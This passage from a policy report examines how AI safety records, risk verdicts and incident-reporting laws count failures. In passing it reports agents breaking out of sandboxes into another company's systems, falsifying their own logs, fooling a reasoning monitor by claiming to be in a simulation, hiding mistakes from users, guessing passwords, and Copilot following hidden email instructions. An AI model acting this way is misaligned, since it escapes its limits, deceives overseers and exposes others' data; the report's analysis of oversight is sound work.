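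The alignment verdicts in both cards are given in words, without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The tenfold rise in the monitoring example above might be one step on this scale, two steps or none.

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a way to make such verdicts more exact. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A software tool then combines the estimates into a risk report card. If an assessor puts the yearly chance of an accident between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the deaths it would cause between 100 and 1,000, the expected number of deaths is between 0.01 and 1 a year. The estimate is still very uncertain, since the top of that range is a hundred times the bottom, but a reader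 can see how uncertain it is and which assumption to dispute.

The wording can also make a revised estimate look like a difference between models. Someone who sees "very low" for Opus 5 and "low" for Mythos 5.1 might conclude that the newer model is more dangerous. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, but better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not cite the audit as the reason for the new rating. Opus 5's rating was based on a comparison with Fable 5, and the August report raised the risk estimate for models of that generation. The July verdict on Opus 5 has therefore lost much of its support, although the model itself has not changed.

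### Behaviour, procedures and openness

A company can have well-behaved models and careless procedures, or the reverse. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant safety risks for that model, but said the same standard would be insufficient for more capable ones. It was sensible to judge risk and procedures separately, though procedures can affect how a model behaves. The January break-in, for example, began with a misconfigured test.

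A lapse in procedure also changed one verdict directly. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the filters that should block help with biological weapons. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, because the models had been running with less protection than it believed. The models were no more capable than before, so a rating of their behaviour alone would have stayed the same.

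The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Scores were lower for information about data, computing power and the effects of models after release. The fall makes safety records harder to check, but it isn't evidence that the systems caused more harm. An average can also fall because an index adds less open companies or uses harder questions.

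Mowshowitz's reaction to the August report shows why these verdicts need separate labels. The report moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. In the same report, Anthropic rated its models as riskier. Averaging a good score for openness with a bad score for risk would hide both. It would also raise a company's overall score for publishing its failures, even though publishing them doesn't undo the harm.

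The documents use quite different rules.

| Verdict | Rule | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and dangerous capabilities | Thresholds, with judgement when test scores are high | A new test, or a new reading of an old one |
| Opus 5 and alignment risk | Comparison with an earlier model | A new verdict on the earlier model |
| August Risk Report on alignment risk | A sum of expected harms, in words, then raised for uncertainty | Evidence about the models or the monitoring |
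| Wisakanto and colleagues' report card | Bands of likelihood and severity, combined by software | Any estimate or assumption that assessors record |
| Transparency index | Average score | Disclosure, or the choice of companies and questions |

### What outside reviewers can check

An outside reviewer can check a developer's reasoning, its evidence or both. For the 2025 pilot report, METR wrote an independent review and another team at Anthropic wrote an internal one. Anthropic gave both groups the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). It then edited the report in response to their comments. The edits probably improved the report, but readers now need the separate reviews to find out where the reviewers originally disagreed.

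The August 2026 report had less outside checking of this kind. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can request an external review of the report but had not done so, and he recommends one next time. The September card does cite outside testing by METR that Anthropic describes as consistent with its own verdict. But that testing concerned the automation of AI research, for which the rating had not changed. METR's investigation of the incidents should be more informative about alignment risk, for which the rating had changed, because its access includes transcripts and staff.

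Critics who see only the published text can still find gaps in the argument. Mowshowitz objects that the main catastrophe scenarios leave out cyberattacks and concentrate on intentional harm by the model. He thinks the Hugging Face intrusion shows that agents can do serious damage incidentally while pursuing another goal. His criticism is about which harms the review covers, so better evidence about the existing scenarios would not answer it. However, he cannot count how often monitoring missed something or repeat a test from the text alone.

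### AI models as reviewers

The logs are too long for people to read in full, so developers and investigators use AI models to search them. Anthropic also uses Claude to review Anthropic's safety documents. Mowshowitz reports that Claude's review of the August Risk Report raised a concern he shares, that a developer who knows what its tests measure may improve the scores without improving the model. An AI reviewer can therefore criticize its developer's argument, but one from the same model family as the system it reviews may share that system's blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

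Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. A new kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, caught all but the Mythos 5 attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitor into concluding that no real harm was occurring. Filters that block dangerous actions as they happen did better. Those on the public version of Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed.

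In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the attack one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. The experiment tested the attacking model rather than a reviewer, but it suggests that a mistaken interpretation can carry over from one step to the next in a long record. An AI reviewer could therefore judge short sections separately before reading the whole record, and judge the actions once with the model's reasoning hidden. Neither method is enough by itself, because some harmful plans can be recognized only across many steps, and the reasoning sometimes contains evidence that is missing from the actions.

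Filtering can also remove evidence before an AI reviewer sees it. In Anthropic's wider search of its logs, Claude saw only the roughly 2% of transcripts that an automated scan had flagged for signs of internet access, so it would not have seen misconduct that left no such signs. The search did find all four known incidents, but four is too few to show that it finds nearly everything. A search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. These four were also probably easier to find than most, because they all came from tests by the same outside partner.

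An AI reviewer might also give too much weight to the start, the end or the most striking part of a log. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a serious action could easily be far from either end. Researchers could test for this by inserting the same harmful action early, midway or late in otherwise identical logs. If the reviewer caught 90% of the late actions but only 75% of the midway ones, with 200 logs for each position, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance. To test the effect of striking events, researchers could add a dramatic but harmless event to half the logs and check whether the reviewer reported a minor, recurring failure less often in those logs. They should score the written summaries separately from the detections, since a reviewer could find every failure and still describe only the most dramatic one.

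## What do reporting rules put into the record, and what do they leave out?

A developer chooses most of what goes into a system card, but reporting laws require it to tell a government about certain failures. Each law sets a reporting threshold, which specifies the type or severity of event that a developer must report. The thresholds for advanced AI are mostly high, so the official record contains mainly the worst events and few routine failures. It does not include how much people used the system.

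### What a high threshold does to a record

Suppose a law required the developers of the three invented systems to report any failure of severity 50 or more. System A's developer would file one report, for its failure of severity 100. The developers of B and C would file none, because all of those systems' failures had a severity of 4. A would look like the only unsafe system, although C did more than four times as much harm. The official record would contain one of the 171 failures and 13% of the total severity.

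A high reporting threshold works better when a few events cause most of the harm. In the earlier example, one failure caused 91% of the harm, so a single report would cover that 91%. But regulators who never see the small failures can't tell whether a few events caused most of the harm.

A large change in safety may also not show up in the reports. Suppose that one failure in 100,000 is severe enough to report and that a system has 10,000 failures in a year. The expected number of reports is 0.1, and the chance of no reports is about 90%. If the number of failures triples, the chance of no reports is still 74%. Two years without a report would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the system had become less safe.

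### California's four triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its reporting duty applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. An event qualifies in any of four cases:

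- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
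- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The last case requires no harm, so SB 53 covers one kind of near miss. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, omits that case and mentions only deaths, injuries and damage above $1 billion.

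Whether an incident must be reported also depends on how the harm happened. If a chatbot encouraged one user's suicide, the incident would probably not qualify, because nobody had stolen the model's weights or lost control of it, and one death is far below the catastrophic level. California's record would therefore omit almost all of the bad self-harm conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues estimated to number in the millions.

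Under SB 53, a report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to give the model's version, the number of similar events or the amount of use. It may, but need not, amend the report if it learns more. Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' break-ins considerably between July and September 2026. A company in that position could leave its first explanation on file.

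Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. Cal OES must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send it confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

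The closest thing in SB 53 to a public safety record is the annual summary of reviewed incidents that Cal OES must send to the legislature and the governor, starting in 2027. The law exempts individual incident reports from public-records requests but not the summary, so the public can probably obtain it. However, the summary must be anonymized and aggregated. If it listed three incidents, a reader could not tell whether they involved one system or three, or how much people had used those systems.

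*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. It recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

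*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. A framework sets out how a developer plans to manage risk, so it contains little about how a system has behaved. An audit could find incidents that a developer had failed to report, if the auditors had access to the developer's logs. But an audit would not lower the reporting threshold, and readers would still need usage figures to calculate an incident rate.

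### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for systems in high-risk uses. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of general-purpose models that the law considers a systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. This test is much broader than California's because one death or one serious breach of rights can be enough. A voluntary Code of Practice helps developers show that they comply and sets reporting deadlines for different kinds of incident.

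For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. That data could include uneventful use, so Article 72 is the most promising of these rules for calculating a failure rate. But it does not require providers to publish the data. A 2026 amendment also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

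The table compares the main rules for general-purpose models with voluntary guidance that US agencies published in October 2026.

| | SB 53 | Article 55 | US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the largest models | Developers of models with systemic risk | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, if they choose to |
| What triggers a report | Certain deaths, injuries and catastrophes, or dangerous deception | A serious incident | A significant action outside the agent's instructions that breaks a control |
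| Do near misses count? | Only some cases of deception | No | Yes |
| Must the report give exposure? | No | No | No |
| Is anything cumulative published? | Anonymized annual summary, sent to the legislature and governor | No requirement | No requirement |

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in Mission Local, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" under California's AI safety law. Cal OES added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI, so the event could appear in the EU's records but not in California's.

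The three triggers that require harm clearly did not apply, since nobody reported a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. It is less clear whether the deception trigger applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software.

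Some agents had also falsified entries in their own logs, which might count as deceiving OpenAI to subvert its monitoring. It is harder to say whether this showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law leaves open to interpretation. Snow gave his answer before the outside investigators published their findings about the logs in late August, so the state had reason to reconsider the question.

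Mission Local also quotes a spokesperson for Governor Newsom, who said that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The law requires an annual review, but only of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. Legislators would have to separately amend the definition of a critical safety incident to lower the threshold that the intrusion did not meet.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. It would also have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not require. Nobody can test his claim about reporting now, but audits might at least have given the state a source of information other than the company.

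An empty official record is weak evidence that nothing has happened. In July, KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed such escapes, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had none. By early September, Meta had also disclosed unauthorized actions by its agents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If Cal OES received no reports in a year, it could not easily tell whether there had been no serious incidents or companies had failed to detect or report them.

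### Voluntary disclosures

Developers can publish more than the law requires, but they set their own threshold for these extra disclosures. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing unexpected or unauthorized model behaviour, along with six case reports. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes cases in which models hid mistakes from users and left instructions for future versions of themselves. OpenAI warned that the reports were not a complete list and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

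A developer's own threshold for disclosure can distort the record. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site, and the company chose not to disclose it at the time. OpenAI later said that this was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Leaving out similar cases is sensible for readers who want to learn about new kinds of failure, but it hides how often failures happen. If a developer published only the first case of each behaviour, a fault that occurred once would look the same as one that occurred a thousand times.

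### The October guidance and the White House task force

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing advanced agents. They were NIST, the national standards institute, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the two main definitions. In a "control incident", one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has put in place. A control near miss is an event that did not become such an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. (The full terms begin with "SI", for "super intelligence", the US administration's name for AI.)

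These definitions would bring many more events into the record than SB 53 does, because they don't require harm. Hoefer points out that an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly qualify, and Hoefer thinks Anthropic's false visa applications look like control incidents too. However, developers could disagree about what "significant" means. One might report an agent that guesses passwords to regain access to a service, while another might dismiss the same behaviour as a minor error.

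The definition also excludes actions directed by an attacker. If a malicious web page tricks a customer's agent into sending private files to a stranger, the agent's action counts as instructed under the guidance. That distinction helps engineers who study why agents exceed their instructions, but the customer's files are still exposed. A safety record of only control incidents would omit this failure.

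The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the guidance is aimed particularly at agents that are not yet in public use. The guidance recommends that organisations share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate, and preserve model weights, logs and blocked actions so that investigators can reconstruct events. The logs could later show how many comparable runs ended without an incident, but none of the ten practices, as National Law Review summarizes them, calls for organisations to report that number.

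A week earlier, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI policy, had demanded that developers immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the task force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but that the announcement included no way to check compliance and no penalty. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, the task force is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days from 4 October, until early February 2027, to submit its recommendations.

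Two other efforts could change the rules. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plan to update its main incident-response guidance, possibly adding a section on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require advanced AI developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents.

A federal reporting requirement could also leave California with less information. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal standard that is about as strict as the state's, or stricter, even if developers then send no reports to the state. Unless the federal government shared the reports it received, California's annual summary could miss the incidents they described.

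### Widening the duty to report

In September, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published seven recommendations for reporting laws. It recommended that lawmakers extend mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommended that they require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Under its proposals, developers would have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they carry them out and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI also proposed piloting safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly.

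Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would cover events like the Hugging Face intrusion, but not most failures that affect ordinary customers.

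GovAI's recommendations would make the record of individual events much fuller. They would help investigators find causes, and reports on near misses could reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. But none of the seven covers reporting exposure or publishing a regular total, so a developer could follow them all and readers could still be unable to calculate a failure rate.

The main objection to wider reporting duties is that candid reports can be used against the company that writes them. Hoefer notes that a report on what engineers knew, and when, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), the business professor Timothy Laseter warns that companies may hide weaknesses if they expect a report to bring punishment or a shutdown.

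SB 53 does little to remove this fear. It exempts reports from public-records requests, but state officials can pass them to other agencies and the federal government. The penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. A company might therefore decide that a candid report would cost more than the fine.

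A safe harbour would change that calculation by making it less risky to report honestly. For example, a law could stop regulators from basing a fine on a promptly filed report, while leaving them free to prove the same facts from other evidence. The protection would need limits, because a company that had caused serious harm could otherwise escape responsibility by reporting it. Misleading reports, such as Cruise's false report on its 2023 crash, should also get no protection. GovAI's proposal for a pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection AI companies would need before they reported more.

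Regulators might also receive too many minor reports to notice the important ones, depending on where lawmakers set the reporting threshold. Anthropic's wider search of its logs found four incidents, so a duty to report break-ins would have produced four reports. If an agent tried to get around a restriction in 0.005% of its responses, a duty to report every attempt would produce 5,000 reports per 100 million responses. Regulators don't need a separate account of each minor attempt, so the developer could report break-ins individually and give one total for the minor attempts, along with the number of responses it had monitored.

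Detailed reports can also help attackers or expose trade secrets. California's legislature cited the risk to public safety in keeping incident reports confidential. That is a good reason to withhold an unpatched flaw or a working attack method, but a weaker one for withholding the number of incidents. SB 53 already lets developers remove sensitive passages from the safety documents they must publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to incident reports once the developer has fixed the flaw.

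## Which report designs would give a fair overall picture?

Broader reporting requirements would reveal more incidents, but to give an overall picture, someone would still have to combine them with the use that went without incident. Drug makers have filed periodic safety reports for decades, and researchers have proposed several report designs for AI, though most are still untested.

### Writing the question down first

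An evaluator who sees the data first can choose a question with a convenient answer. System C's developer, for example, could decide in January to report only on December, when the system had no failures. The evaluation contract that Lin and colleagues propose would make this harder. Before interpreting any data, the evaluator writes down the capability being judged, the outcome that represents it, the exposure, the conditions of use, how the data are collected and what the system is compared with.

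The contract is meant to prevent five kinds of mismatch between data and claims. The examples in the table come from cases discussed earlier.

| Mismatch | Example | What the contract must state |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Treating few human takeovers as proof of a safe car | The capability, and why the measured event represents it |
| Exposure | Calling ChatGPT the most dangerous chatbot because it appears in the most incidents | The uses in which a failure could have happened |
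| Domain | Comparing Autopilot, used mainly on motorways, with all US driving | The users, places and conditions that the claim covers |
| Capture | Treating a count of news stories as a count of failures | How people notice, classify and release the events |
| Governance | Treating transcripts that OpenAI selected as the whole record | Who holds the data, who chose the comparison and who can check it |

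If an evaluator wanted to claim that system C was less safe than system B last year, the contract would have to explain how each developer finds failures. If B's developer waited for complaints while C's scanned every session, readers would know that before they compared B's 60 failures with C's 110.

The contract does not include a reporting period or severity weights, so an evaluator could complete it and still judge C by December alone. Evaluators could add the fixed timeframe from Mengesha and colleagues' monitoring question and state their severity weights in advance.

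A contract also can't recover information that nobody recorded. Lin and colleagues therefore want developers to plan for evaluation before deployment. A chatbot company that doesn't log which version answered each conversation can't later calculate each version's failure rate.

Lin and colleagues call the contract conceptual and leave testing it to future work. In a simple trial, researchers could give two groups of analysts the same records and ask only one group to write a contract before writing their reports. Independent reviewers could then count the claims in each group's reports that went beyond the data.

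### Adding up users' reports

News-based databases miss failures that are too dull or too scattered to become a story. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting reports about a single system directly from the people it affects. An administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns, such as an unusual number of reports from one group, lead to action.

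Dai and colleagues' main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users posted examples online, including replies that encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. The researchers think this informal reporting worked because the failure affected many kinds of user and made entertaining posts. Accounts of people developing spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT appeared on Reddit at about the same time, but had brought no comparable response by that June, when the paper came out. That problem was also harder to fix, so the way people reported it may explain only part of the difference.

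Older reporting systems show why someone has to combine the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company, which must respond, but does not look for patterns across complaints. Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation resulting from its complaint database as a whole. The US vaccine reporting system, by contrast, checks whether reports of a side effect are more frequent than expected. Doctors first noticed cases of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that sorting the reports by age and sex from the start could have identified that group sooner.

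Reporting rates for each group addresses a common objection to overall rates, that an average can hide harm concentrated in one group. In a Mozilla study of videos that YouTube users regretted watching, people who did not speak English were the worst affected. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) reports that failures linked to patients' race, recorded in a US database of medical-device incidents, informed new guidelines on who should take part in trials of such devices.

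A group may send more reports because its members are more willing to complain. Suppose that 30% of the reports about a chatbot come from a group that makes up 5% of its users. If everyone is equally likely to report a failure, the group's failure rate is about eight times that of other users, since (0.30 / 0.05) / (0.70 / 0.95) = 8.1. If members of the group are twice as likely to report, the ratio is about four. If they are eight times as likely, there may be no difference. In one statistical method that Dai and colleagues describe, analysts set a limit in advance on how much reporting habits can vary, and raise an alarm only if the pattern goes beyond what that variation could explain.

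User reports are also poor at revealing rare failures. If 1% of the people affected by system C's 110 failures reported them, the administrator would receive about one report a year. User reports suit frequent, moderate problems in widely used systems, if users can tell that something went wrong. They cannot replace a failure rate, because nobody knows what share of failures are reported.

As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. It is hard to decide who should run one. A developer has the usage data and can fix the AI system, but it can ignore or hide the findings. An outside group is more independent, but it has little information beyond the reports and may run out of money.

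### Recording enough to find the cause

A reviewer who doesn't know why a severe failure happened can easily dismiss it as a freak event or assume that it proves a general flaw. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information investigators need to decide between such explanations. It looks for causes in the system's design and training, the circumstances of the task, and errors the agent made during the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding information.

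One recommendation is that an incident report give the exact version of the model and system, non-sensitive settings, the tools the agent could use, and logs with private details removed. Developers would keep more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it, including full logs, the agent's written reasoning and a list of changes between versions.

Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data, without the user doing anything. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a request from its user or had identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two problems would need different fixes, and without the logs outsiders couldn't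 judge how much risk remained after Microsoft's repair.

Logs are useful only if they are kept long enough. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. The false police tip discussed earlier took 72 days to detect. If a customer's agent had sent it and Anthropic had detected no breach, the logs would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as financial decisions, although longer storage increases the risk to privacy.

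The framework would make individual incidents much easier to explain, and exact version numbers would let readers assign failures to the right version. It does not include the number of comparable tasks that ended well, so it would not produce an incident rate. No secure shared channel exists for such sensitive reports, and until laws require the framework, developers can choose whether to use it. Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about legal liability discourages full reporting.

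### The periodic report for medicines

Medicine makers face a similar problem because trials before approval involve a limited number of closely monitored patients, and rare harms may appear only when many more people take the drug. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013) sets out a common format for reviewing what companies learn after approval. ICH is an international body that coordinates medicine regulation.

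In many regions, companies report every six months for at least the first two years after approval, and sometimes less often after that. A company on this schedule cannot wait for a quiet month before it reports. Each report has a fixed cut-off date, and a report covering six months or a year is normally due within 70 days of that date.

The report gives figures for the latest interval beside cumulative figures since the medicine first went on sale. Giving both would help with a record such as system C's. Suppose C had no failures in 10 million sessions in its second year. The interval figure would be 0 failures per million sessions, and the cumulative figure would be 5.5. Readers would miss the 110 earlier failures if they saw only the interval figure, and most of the improvement if they saw only the cumulative one.

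Companies also estimate how many patients have taken the medicine. If they can't count patients, they may use prescriptions or days of treatment, and sales as a last resort. They must describe the method and its limits. If they change the method, they must show both results in that report, so a rate can't appear to fall just because the method changed.

Several other parts of the format deal with problems that arise in AI safety records:

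- A section on errors covers patterns of actual and potential medication errors, even if nobody was hurt. This resembles a record of near misses.
- A table of possible new risks gives the date when the company learned of each one and whether it is still investigating.
- A section on late-breaking information covers important findings made after the cut-off. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 could have used such a section for the break-ins that staff discovered on the day it was dated.
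- The company must identify important missing information, such as groups of patients it knows little about. It must also say so when it has nothing to put in a section.

The report ends with a judgement of whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The guideline sets no formula for this, but the company must explain its assumptions and weighting. A safety record has no equivalent section, which is a limitation when a chatbot harms some people and helps others.

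The format has been in force since 2013, which shows that companies can produce such reports, but not that the format leads to better verdicts. The guideline leaves urgent warnings to a separate system, so periodic reports would supplement incident reports, not replace them. A medicine's active substance stays the same between reports, whereas a developer may release several versions of an AI system, so a report on AI would also need a breakdown by version.

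### Similar proposals for AI

The closest AI proposal appears to come from healthcare. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) propose periodic updates on medical AI systems, modelled on the reports for medicines. The updates would draw on data from different hospitals, times and clinical settings, and on patients' and staff's experiences of the system. They also recommend a table of known harms, arranged by seriousness and frequency, that includes either the risks for particular groups of patients or a statement that no reliable information exists.

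A report that borrows medicine's frequency labels should say whether they refer to sessions or people. On the scale used for drugs, "common" means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, and "very rare" means fewer than 1 in 10,000. Per session, systems A, B and C would all be "very rare", because even C fails only once in about 91,000 sessions. But someone who used C for 1,000 sessions in a year would have about a 1.1% chance of at least one failure that year, which is "common".

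*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a more frequent review for clinical AI, in which senior clinicians and safety staff would meet weekly or monthly, and also after an incident, a sudden change in performance or an update. They would consider performance figures together with incident and near-miss reports. They would also judge severity partly by how long a problem had persisted, which directly addresses duration neglect.

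Other proposals cover parts of a periodic report. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* recommends regularly retesting AI medical devices whose unpredictable outputs could harm patients. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues want developers and other businesses that use advanced models to submit structured incident data, and Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* argues to policymakers for this kind of reporting. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) considers more broadly what regulators of general-purpose models could learn from US medicine regulation.

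Some developers already publish recurring reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a series that OpenAI published at irregular intervals from February 2024 to October 2025. That series covers malicious uses of OpenAI's models, which are only one part of a safety record. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover a wider range of dangers but concentrate on catastrophic harm. Unlike a medicine maker's periodic report, neither series covers everything that went wrong since the previous report.

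### One page for three systems

A short report can still include the most useful parts of these designs. Balendran and colleagues mention a one-page "Model facts" label for clinical machine-learning models, but note that such documents mostly describe performance and are rarely meant for patients. The page below focuses on failures instead.

It uses the invented systems A, B and C, with some new details. Use was steady throughout the year, A and B each stayed on one version, and C's developer released version 2 on 1 December. The near misses, the breakdown by language and the gaps in observation are also invented.

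| January to December | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Worst event, and its share of the severity total | 100 (100%) | 4 (1.7%) | 4 (0.9%) |
| Failures by severity | 1 of severity 100 | 60 of severity 4 | 110 of severity 4 |
| Severity total | 100 | 240 | 440 |
| Failures per million sessions, with 95% interval | 0.1 (0.003–0.56) | 6 (4.6–7.7) | 11 (9.0–13.3) |
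| Severity per million sessions, with 95% interval | 10 (0.25–56) | 24 (18–31) | 44 (36–53) |
| Failures per million sessions, by version | One version | One version | Version 1: 12. Version 2: none so far, but up to 7.2 not ruled out |
| Near misses | 12, all potentially of severity 100 | 20, none above severity 4 | 35, none above severity 4 |
| Failures per million sessions, by language | Too few to compare | English: 2.1. Other languages: 80 | English: 11. Other languages: 11 |
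| Not observed | Near misses in the 30% of sessions without logs | Harm that appeared after a session ended | About half of December's failures, judging by past delays |

The report gives the worst event's share of total severity so that readers can see how representative it is. A had only one failure, so that event accounts for all of its severity. C had 110 equally severe failures, so a report that described only one would leave out 99% of the severity.

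Under these weights, C did the most harm over the past year, and the total prevents readers from ranking it as the safest based on its clean December. The intervals matter more for predicting future harm. A's severity per million sessions could plausibly be anything from 0.25 to 56, because the estimate depends on one failure. That range includes both B's and C's rates, so A's lower total does not show that it will do less harm next year.

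Severity weights are the easiest part of the page to dispute. Readers can apply their own weights to the count at each severity, and the report could also state the two ratios given earlier, 60 and 110, at which A's total overtakes B's and C's. Readers would then only have to agree on whether the right ratio is above or below each figure, which is easier than agreeing on an exact weight. If they still disagree, the report should give both rankings.

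C's versions are listed separately because combining them would hide a probable improvement, while looking only at version 2 would suggest that C no longer fails. Version 2 ran for about 833,000 sessions in December, and the developer expects to have found only half of that month's failures so far. The upper bound on its failure rate is therefore 3 / (0.5 × 0.833), or 7.2 per million sessions. That is well below version 1's rate of 12, so the improvement is probably real, but version 2 could still be slightly worse than B. The next report should revise December's figures as more failures are found.

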